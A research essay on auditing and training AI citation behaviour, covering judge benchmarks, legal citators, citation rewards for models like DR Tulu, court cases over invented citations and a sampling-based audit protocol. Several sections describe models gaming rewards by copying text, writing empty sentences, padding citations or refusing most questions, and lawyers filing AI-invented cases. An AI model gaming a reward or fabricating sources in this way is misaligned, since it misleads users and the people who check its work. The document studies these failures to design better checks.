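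For example, one passage puts Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as 2.0. In other pairs, the stronger claim turns "may" into "will", a correlation into a cause, a finding about children into one about all patients, or a dated report into a statement about the present. A judge passes if it scores the fair claim higher than the stronger one.

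Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a combined failure rate of 47.2 percent on pairs when asked an ordinary question about support. A simple count of shared words failed on 32.8 percent. The comparison slightly favors the word count, because ties count as failures and the judges had only three scores to choose from. But when a judge gives both claims the same score, an editor still can't tell which wording to print.

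When the judges were explicitly asked whether the evidence justified the strength of the claim, the failure rate fell to 24.5 percent. Adding irrelevant criteria to the prompt brought no such improvement, so longer instructions alone do not explain the gain. Wang and colleagues chose passages that are easy to overstate, so their figures are not failure rates for ordinary text. But the results do show that "Does this passage support the claim?" is too vague a question for a judge. The judges noticed false causes more easily than errors in numbers, dates and hedges.

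### Is the case still good law?

An old source can be accurate, independent and fairly reported but no longer be authoritative. Lawyers use citators to catch overruled cases such as *Plessy*. Companies including vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage have tried to build new citators in recent years, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports on another that relies on AI. The established services disagree so often that a developer can't simply copy their labels.

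Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, therefore used Paul Hellyer's corrected labels from his study of citator errors. They kept 239 pairs of cases for which they could obtain the later opinion and asked four models how that opinion treated the earlier case. Any label that Hellyer had accepted for a pair counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels that citators use, at 67.7 percent.

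These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65 percent. That answer, which means that the later court narrowed the earlier case or declined to apply it to new facts, was acceptable in 156 of the 239 pairs. A lawyer cares most about the 30 pairs in which the earlier case had lost its authority, for example because a court had overruled it. Gemini identified 21 of these and wrongly flagged 4 other pairs.

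Some mistakes were subtle, as when the model concluded that a court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler* when the court had corrected a party's overbroad reading of it. Others involved fine legal distinctions, such as the one between criticizing a case and questioning it. Demir and Canbaz therefore also rate treatments by severity, from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case, and measure how far the model's rating is from the correct one. Calling an overruled case neutral counts as a four-point error, while confusing two kinds of criticism counts as no error. Gemini's average error was about 0.4 points. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models saw the whole later opinion or only the relevant paragraphs, which matters because finding those paragraphs is part of the work.

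Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models whole opinions from 236 Supreme Court overrulings. When asked which case or cases the Court had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. GPT-5 scored 82 percent on decisions since 1954 but only 35 percent on those before 1882, a sample of just 17. That weakness would matter to historians, who read older prose more often than lawyers do.

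When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. Because the correct answer was always yes, the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly say that a valid case had been overruled. Free Law Project (2025) designed an experiment that could measure this, with 149 overruled Supreme Court opinions in a sample of about 1,000. It is also having experts label how later courts treated earlier cases, but the labels cover only negative treatment (Free Law Project, *Citator Annotation Updates*, 2025).

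All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But both completed studies give the model the later opinion, while a working citator first has to find it among millions. A model that never retrieves that opinion will report an overruled case as still valid, however well the model understands what it reads. *LaunderBench* has a similar gap because it supplies the page where the claim began, which real searches often miss.

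### Motive, genre and forgery

These tests cover independence better than any other question in Langlois and Seignobos's manual, because a designer who writes the pages knows which one copied which. They barely test for the author's motives. Naphade removed web addresses and dates from the passages, and ForceBench leaves out the authority of the source. The weak original sources in *LaunderBench* often reveal their own weakness, as the blogger does by admitting to a guess. A company praising its own product, or a politician writing memoirs thirty years later, would not add such an admission.

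Genre comes up mainly in the *LaunderBench* cases that begin with fiction or satire, and a careful reader could recognize most of these as such from the text alone. Guicciardini's speeches are harder to doubt, because nothing in the text indicates that historians of his time composed speeches for the people they wrote about, so the reader has to know this already.

None of the tests includes a forgery. The controls in *LaunderBench* reward a model for accepting a laboratory report and a registry entry at face value, though a forger like Vrain-Lucas could have fabricated both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13 of the 96 controls, partly because the web addresses were obvious placeholders, and the benchmark counted this as excessive caution. In another control, Claude Opus 4.8 objected that three measurements made by different methods "would not normally converge on the same figure". Langlois and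 Seignobos taught historians to be suspicious of that kind of agreement. Opus lost the point because the designers had made the records independent, and a model trained on that score would learn to stop raising such objections.

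## Can citation checks be used to train models?

Many recent projects that train models on a check use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and software scores each one. GRPO then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Nobody has to write a perfect answer for the model to imitate, but the model can learn from a question only if some of its answers score better than others.

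Training uses only an answer's score, so it also reinforces the check's mistakes. Scattered mistakes do limited harm. The judges tested on court opinions accepted many wrong pages, but they accepted right pages more often, so a model would still score better by citing the right page. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous. A model writes many thousands of answers during training, and if some have a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, training makes that feature more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

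OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early attempts to train models to cite evidence. WebGPT searched the web and collected extracts to support its answers, and GopherCite backed its answers with exact quotations. People compared pairs of answers, and the developers trained another model to predict which answer people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. Newer systems often have an LLM judge check each claim instead.

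### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, give a full formula for a citation reward. DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, is a fairly small open model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report. Each snippet of text that its search tools return has an ID, and the model attaches these IDs to its claims. The reward works as follows:

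1. Software extracts the claims from the report, along with the IDs cited for each.
2. An LLM judge reads all the snippets cited for a claim together and scores recall: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. It scores 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
3. The judge scores precision as 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. An uncited claim scores 1.
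4. Software combines the two into a claim score, 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), and averages the claim scores.
5. Software also calculates the share of cited IDs that resolve, meaning that they match a snippet the model received.

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

Suppose a report makes three claims about George Harrison and cites five IDs, one of which the model invented.

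| Claim | What the cited snippets contain | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in February 1943. | The full date of birth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| His first solo album came out in November 1968. | The year, but not the month | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| He died in Los Angeles. | The date of his death, but not the place | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Average claim score = (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56

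Citation reward = 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 4/5 ≈ 0.65

A report whose citations all resolve but support none of its claims would still earn 0.4. GRPO makes this less of a problem because it only compares reports with one another. Once the model has stopped inventing IDs, every report gets the same 0.4, and only the claim scores separate good reports from bad ones.

The formula has other weaknesses. ALCE penalizes each irrelevant citation, but DR Tulu's judge assesses all of a claim's snippets together. If the Harrison report added five real but useless IDs to its first claim, and the judge still found the snippets relevant as a group, the share of IDs that resolve would rise to nine in ten and the reward to about 0.69. A claim that needs no citation also gets a full score, so a report could earn a perfect 1 with one well-supported claim and a page of statements that need no citation.

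Shao and colleagues also use rubrics, which provide most of the training signal. Each rubric lists what a good answer to a question should contain. A language model writes the rubrics after searching for relevant documents, and adds to them during training by comparing DR Tulu's latest reports. If the comparison shows that DR Tulu is copying snippets word for word to improve its citation scores, the language model can add a criterion that penalizes copying.

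### What the reward changed

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on 100 questions about scientific literature. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in this test, so the improvement isn't limited to the training judge's scores.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because scores had levelled off and the checks were slowing training. Each step involved 256 reports, and the finished model puts about 36 citations in a report. They switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had fallen. They also ran steps 650 to 1,300 both with and without it, and overall scores on the science questions were almost the same, at 86.4 and 86.7. But that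 comparison started after the model had probably done most of its learning from the reward, and it doesn't give citation scores separately.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence by listing scores for earlier versions of DR Tulu. Citation precision was 90.6 after 1,000 steps, 88.6 after 1,900, while the reward was off, and 90.5 in the finished model. Recall fell from 76.1 to 73.7 to 71.6 over the same three versions. Turning the reward back on late in training may have restored precision, but recall kept falling. The differences are small, and some could be noise.

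DeepRubric's model, which is the same size as DR Tulu, gets 20 percent of its reward from citation quality and 50 percent from rubrics. The rest depends on using the right format and searching enough. During reinforcement learning, its citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Training took about 750 hours of processor time, compared with 9,700 for the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu. Zhu and colleagues vary the rubrics but keep the citation reward fixed, so they don't isolate its effect either.

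One study provides a good way to test a reward before training on it. It took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the altered version 93.9 percent of the time with rubrics built from specific source passages, compared with 86.8 percent for rubrics that a model wrote after searching with the finished question. A developer could test a citation reward the same way, by moving some citations to the wrong claims and checking that the score falls.

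A judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains. When Shao and colleagues used DR Tulu's own starting model to write the rubrics and judge the reports, the average benchmark score after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower than with the GPT judges. A high reward doesn't guarantee quality, though. A version of DR Tulu that skipped the preparatory training on example reports earned the highest reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks.

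### Rewarding the paper a human cited

Developers can avoid using a judge if they already know the right citation. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, hid the citation in each, and trained a small model to find the missing paper. The model can search a scholarly database, inspect results and choose a paper within five actions. It gets a reward of 1 if it chooses the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

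Training on only 350 passages raised the model's success rate on 299 newer passages from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. A much larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0 percent without this training. The smaller model also improved on biomedical papers, from 42.9 to 54.1 percent, although it was trained only on computer science. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the model's search results 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent, but the model became only slightly better at recognizing it there.

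The model earns this reward by choosing the source the human author cited, even if that citation is wrong. If as many of these citations were wrong as Baethge and Jergas estimate for medicine, about 60 of the 350 training passages would reward the model for choosing a bad source and give it nothing for finding a better one. Isolated errors would mostly add noise, because nothing in the passage predicts them, but widespread errors are easier to learn. For example, a model trained on the hundreds of publications that misused the 1980 opioid letter would get the full reward for misusing it too.

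Choi and colleagues leave it to a later stage to check whether a cited paper supports the passage. They also kept only passages whose cited paper came up in a search using the passage's words, which probably removed some of the strangest citations but not the common errors. A developer could run a support checker over the training pairs before training and drop the doubtful ones. Giving the model credit for citing other suitable papers would also help.

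### Models that score well by copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how rewarding models for support can make their answers worse. They based the reward on the share of a model's sentences that a small checking model judged to be supported by the supplied passages. They call this support "faithfulness". The answers had no individual citations, so the checker compared each sentence with all the passages.

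A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass a citation check. In a set of AI answers that people labelled, 1.9 percent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 percent of the sentences the models wrote themselves. If a model with those error rates copied 40 percent of its sentences, about 92 percent of all its sentences would be supported. If it copied 80 percent, the figure would rise to 96 percent, although the sentences it wrote itself would be no more reliable.

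The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. All figures except length are percentages. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of the expected facts that appeared in the answers.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
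|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Support reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

With the plain reward, the model wrote a few copied words and stopped. When the developers penalized copying, it refused to answer most questions. In every case, the reward went up while the answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

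GRPO makes the problem worse because it normally adjusts a whole answer at once. If an answer scores well, its copied and empty sentences become more likely along with its good ones. The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words come from runs of five or more words that also appear in a passage.
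- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages, with more credit the more confident the checker is.

The software then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers to that question. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a well-supported one. Ordinary GRPO made all three more likely, while the new method made only the well-supported sentence more likely and the other two less likely.

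They tested the remedy on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by 38 percent, and the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves rose by 46 percent. The answers did not become shorter or more evasive. Human annotators confirmed part of this on one model, finding that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 percent before training to 24.8 percent after. This is strong evidence that developers can close the loophole, at least for models of this size.

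The copying test only matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before in 17 of 20 comparisons, but longer training might change that. The remedy also gives no credit for an exact quotation, which is often the best evidence a historian can offer. Developers who want quotations could score them separately and require quotation marks, since the problem with these answers was that they presented copied text as the model's own.

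### How much text should a citation cover?

Anyone designing a citation reward also has to decide how much text one citation covers. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models to answer questions and cite the blocks. An LLM judge scored the citations for precision and recall.

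Citing single sentences worked badly. In one case, the model cited only a sentence that named Alberic III, which didn't support the answer because the relationship it was about was described in the sentences that followed. With larger blocks, one citation covered both the name and the relationship. Blocks of four to eight sentences usually worked best, though block size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

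The largest differences in the study probably overstate the benefit of citing blocks of text instead of single sentences. Wang and colleagues compared statements with similar amounts of cited text. For Llama-70B, statements supported by about ten separate sentences scored 0.37, and those supported by a single block of eight scored 0.67. But statements for which the model gathers ten scattered sentences may be harder to support. A fairer test used half of the questions to find the best block size for each type of task, then applied that size to the other half. This raised citation scores by 16 to 30 percent compared with single sentences. The scoring rule still favors large blocks, because it counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is.

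These results come from prompting existing models, so training might teach a model to cite single sentences well. Wang and colleagues also did not measure how long people took to check the citations. For now, a developer has good reason to let a model cite a short paragraph, which is more exact than many page references.

### Wrong pages

Pinpoint citation has the most convenient data of the scholarly practices that could become training signals. A developer can take a real legal citation, change the page number, and label the result as bad. *Is this Citation on Point?* used this method to test models. Court opinions could supply a huge number of these examples, though some would be mislabelled.

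A related reward already exists for images. *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures of pages and to draw a box around the evidence. Part of the reward is the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the evidence fills a tenth of the page, a model that cites the whole page gets only 0.1 for this part. Across three benchmarks, the overlap was on average 26 percent higher than with ordinary retrieval. Adding the citation rewards also raised answer accuracy by about 6 percent.

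The same formula would work for page numbers. A model that cited pages 460 to 469 for something on page 462 would earn a tenth of the credit. Without the formula, it could cite that whole range and be marked right.

None of the projects above tried training a checker on wrong pages. Such a checker could do well by counting shared words, because the right page usually has more words in common with the claim. A writer trained against that checker would learn to borrow the page's wording. The wrong pages should therefore include some with similar wording but a different meaning, such as a page where the court describes an argument it later rejects.

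### Citation signals as graded labels

Court opinions also contain many citations with signals such as *see*, *cf.* and *but see*, so a developer could reward a model for choosing the same signal as the judge who wrote the opinion. None of these training projects did this, and the idea remains untested.

The obvious way to score a model's choice of citation signal is easy to game. Suppose the scale runs from no signal through *see* and *cf.* to *but see*, and a model gets one point for matching the judge's choice and loses a third of a point for each step away from it. If judges use no signal 45 percent of the time, *see* 45 percent, and the others 5 percent each, a model that always wrote *see*, without reading anything, would average 0.8. Training on equal numbers of each signal would reduce this to 0.67, and also scoring only exact matches would reduce it to 0.25.

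The pairs of fair and overstated claims in ForceBench are another possible source of graded labels. These labels are closer to what developers want because they concern the strength of the wording rather than a legal convention. But ForceBench is small, and a model could avoid overstatement by putting "may" in every sentence. Developers would also need to add claims that are too weak for their evidence and penalize those.

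### Credit only for independent sources

A model could earn credit for each separate origin it cites, so four pages repeating a blogger's guess would count once. The matched pairs in *LaunderBench*, which differ only in their links, would make good training examples, though training on them is also untested.

On real web pages, this reward could encourage models to cite websites that copy without credit. If software detects copying by looking for visible links, it will count these websites as independent, and a model will get a higher reward for citing them than for citing websites that acknowledge their sources. Looking for shared mistakes, as Dong and colleagues did with bookshop listings, would catch only some of the uncredited copying.

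A safer version would use invented pages to train the model to describe how sources depend on one another, and would leave the number of sources out of the reward. The model could lose credit for saying "several sources confirm" when those sources share an origin. It might then never mention agreement, so the training set would also need cases in which independent agreement is important evidence.

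### Contrary evidence

DR Tulu's reward can already give credit for citing a contrary source, depending on how the model presents it. If a report states that West German opinion turned to fear in 1964 and cites both the readers' letters and Schuhmann's study, the judge may lower the score because the evidence conflicts. If the report adds a sentence stating that Schuhmann dates the change to the late 1970s, her study fully supports that sentence. The reward therefore allows a model to report disagreement but does not penalize a model that leaves it out.

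Rubrics could fill this gap. About 42 percent of DeepRubric's criteria concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning rather than particular facts. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about genetic diseases and gave a report credit if at least one statement described how its sources related to each other, for example by conflicting. They used this measure only for testing, and a model trained on it could earn credit by adding one such sentence to every report.

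No project here directly rewarded a model for finding a contrary source that it could have ignored. Training data could include *but see* citations and the disputed questions that Naphade used, which have web pages on both sides. A model would probably game such a reward by inventing controversy. It could attach a crank's website to every established fact, and a support checker would confirm that the crank disagrees. To prevent this, developers would need examples in which the sources agree and the model loses credit for reporting a dispute, as well as some measure of a source's worth.

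### Declining to answer

Researchers have more experience with abstention. GopherCite could decline to answer when its predicted score was low. Training data for abstention are easy to create because a developer can remove the passages that contain the answer. Experiments by Pham and colleagues show that a badly designed reward can make a model refuse too often or too rarely. When trained with the penalty for copying, Qwen3.5-9B refused about 80 percent of questions on average across the five sets. With Authored-Sentence Credit, it refused 0.2 percent, down from 4.9 percent before training. Models trained with this method also tended to answer when the passages did not contain the answer, and the LLM judge preferred the original model's refusals in those cases. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate reward for justified refusals.

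A simple scoring rule would discourage models from both guessing and refusing too often. If a correct, supported answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and a refusal earns 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A model that refuses every question scores 0. Developers can raise the penalty for wrong answers in fields such as law, where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

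The rule is harder to apply to an agent that does its own searching, because the agent could earn credit for Jing's NO_EVIDENCE marker just by searching badly. The reward would have to depend on whether the collection contains the answer, not on what the agent found. A developer can know this for a fixed archive with planted questions, but not for the open web.

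## Auditing AI writing: who checks, and what must be recorded

Most people who read an AI answer never open its sources, but opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to check the citations in a brief, so court cases show what happens when someone checks them.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York, and his lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes his finding that two of the passenger's lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

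Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark warning lawyers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then copied in the full text of the fake decision and added links from it to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days. Until then, a program that only checked whether the text of *Varghese* appeared in a respected database would have found it.

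### What the number of cases means

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began a public database of court decisions about AI errors like these. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough, though he includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. He sorts most errors into three categories: fabricated sources, false quotes from real sources, and misrepresentations of real sources.

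The database had 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. Vaquill says the database's own page listed 2,184 on 10 October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 on 23 November.

These totals can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many of those were bad. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about. Totals also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

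Robert reports that the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible. But the later figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. The fall could also partly reflect a shift from fabricated cases to misrepresented ones, which are harder to notice.

### Who answers for a false citation

Some American courts responded to *Mata* by making lawyers disclose their use of AI. Florida has now replaced such local requirements with a single rule, which its Supreme Court explains in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing, including people without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." Judges can punish violations with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and lower courts may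 no longer impose their own AI disclosure rules.

The Florida rule applies to citations regardless of how they were produced, so a lawyer who invented a case without any software would break it too. But the rule does not define "accurately cited", so it is unclear whether a lawyer breaks it by citing a real case, with the right volume and page, for a claim the case does not support.

Courts elsewhere also hold the person who signed the filing responsible. In *Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Courts often can't establish which tool caused the problem. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the tool was identified in only 34. Ninety percent of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or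 fewer, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file, so this doesn't show that small firms are more careless.

In Vaquill's count from October 2026, 885 of the American cases involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. Of the cases involving lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction. The penalties vary widely. On the same day in May 2026, one federal court disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations, and another imposed no sanction for three fabricated cases. Honesty afterwards seems to matter. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, but wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologized.

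### Following one author's footnotes

An auditor who wants to know whether a writer handles evidence fairly needs to search more systematically than an opposing lawyer, who looks for errors that will help win the case. Historians have an example from a libel trial in London in 2000. David Irving, a British author of books about Hitler and the Second World War, had sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, after Lipstadt accused him of denying the Holocaust and distorting evidence. The defendants argued that her accusations were true and hired the Cambridge historian Richard Evans to examine Irving's work.

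In *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, a report of about 740 pages, Evans followed Irving's footnotes to their sources. His case studies include Hitler's 1924 trial, the November 1938 pogrom and the statistics for the bombing of Dresden. His researchers did not rely on Irving to find evidence. In Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Day 22 Transcript*, Irving asks whether they had found three Foreign Office documents through Irving's copies or footnotes, and Evans replies that they "went straight to the Public Record Office." Irving could question the audit this way because Evans had cited his own sources.

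Irving claimed that any distortions were honest mistakes. The judge examined nearly 20 of them and found that Irving had consistently twisted the facts in favour of the Nazis (The Independent, *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving*). The judgment describes the misrepresentation as persistent and deliberate.

The direction of the mistakes matters because a careless historian should sometimes err against Hitler too. If each of 20 mistakes were equally likely to favour or harm him, the chance of all 20 favouring him would be about one in a million. That figure would exaggerate the evidence against Irving, because the defence was looking for distortions that favoured Hitler and had little reason to list others. The court had the documents, so it did not need the calculation. An auditor using this kind of calculation must take the mistakes from a random sample.

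### Auditing deep-research reports

Automated audits cover far more text in much less depth. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used 130 research questions to test 14 models that search the web and write cited reports. Software paired each sentence with its citations and tried to open the cited pages. An LLM judge then decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test.

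| Model | Page opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks on a citation and finds a working page about the right subject still knows little about whether the page supports the claim.

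More searching made the models' citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its search tools only twice, 79 percent of its citations passed the factual test, compared with 17 percent when they allowed up to 150 uses. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources, but don't give the number of citations behind each figure.

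Onweller and colleagues' method probably overstates the failures. Like Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, they have the judge consider one source at a time, so a sentence that needs two sources can wrongly fail. If agents that search more also combine more sources in a sentence, this could explain part of the decline. The software also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong to only some of them. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

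Individual errors can be easier to interpret than these averages. One investment report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) claimed that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price of a corporate takeover, $35 billion, but cited a page that would not open. The benchmark's developers found no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. This is likely but not certain, because the archive doesn't have every page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* puts the share of invented web addresses at 3 to 13 percent.

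### Fabricated references in medical journals

Scientific papers have no opposing lawyer to check their references, and invented ones can stay in print. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They classified 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. HealthDay (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

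The true number is probably higher, because the audit left out the 23 percent of references without a PubMed identifier, the number that a large medical index assigns to each article. An invented article has no such number of its own, so many fakes may be among these unchecked references. Practical Neurology (2026) adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes the software missed. The audit also could not determine whether AI, misconduct or something else had caused the errors.

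Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to The Decoder. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives two publishers' responses. Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the citations are affected. PLOS was exploring automatic screening and does not treat every invented reference as misconduct.

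Two former editors of medical journals want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. In one paper, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fake, but 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two such references. Retracting all of these papers would give authors a stronger reason to check their references, but it would also remove some sound results.

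### An audit protocol

These examples suggest a procedure that a developer, a customer or a regulator could use on a collection of AI reports:

1. Decide which reports to cover, what counts as an error and which kinds of bias to look for.
2. Split the reports into single claims and draw a random sample, including claims with no citation.
3. Open a stored copy of each cited source, as the system received it, and look for the supporting passage.
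4. Have two people grade every sampled claim separately, without seeing each other's grades or any from software.
5. Record how serious each error is and which way it leans.
6. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and give the developer every grade and passage so that it can challenge them.

The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer must be. Suppose an auditor expects about 10 percent of claims to be wrong and wants an estimate within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The usual formula is:

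sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) / margin²

= 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. A margin of 1 point would require about 3,457 claims. The total number of claims in the collection hardly matters if it is large.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Claims in one report often aren't, because an agent that misreads a source may repeat the mistake. If the auditor takes several claims from each report, the sample has to grow by this factor:

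1 + (claims per report − 1) × correlation between errors in the same report

If the auditor checks ten claims per report and the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9, from 384 claims to about 730. Taking one claim from each of 384 reports avoids this increase.

Random sampling is likely to miss rare errors. If one reference in 24,000 is fake, as in the medical papers, a sample of 384 references has less than a 2 percent chance of containing one. Software should look up every reference instead, and a person should search for each one it can't find. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows why the human search matters. An earlier version of the paper reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey articles on language models could not be traced. A reader's question prompted a new audit that corrected this result,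 and the paper now warns that faults in the checking tool can produce such results.

### Grading, agreement and direction

*CompareDR* (2026) gives each claim two grades, one for whether the cited source supports it and one for whether all the available evidence does. An auditor could grade four claims about Amazon, the takeover and George Harrison as follows.

| Claim and citation | Cited source | All evidence |
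|---|---|---|
| The Amazon investigation closed in February 2024; the cited page gives 3 November | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The takeover cost $35 billion; the cited page does not open | Insufficient material | Supported |
| Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968; the source gives only the year | Partial | Supported |
| Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*; no source | Not cited | Supported |

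Grading the claim and its citation separately stops a true claim from hiding a bad citation. A page that won't open counts as insufficient material, not as a contradiction, but the auditor should separately mark any address that appears to be invented. For the most important claims, the auditor should also trace the cited page's information back to its original source. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to the reliability of its source.

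The two readers will sometimes disagree. Suppose both fail 30 of the 384 claims, one reader alone fails another 10, and the other alone fails another 14. They agree on 94 percent of the claims, which sounds impressive. But most claims are sound, and two people who failed the same numbers of claims at random would agree 81 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

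= (0.94 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.68

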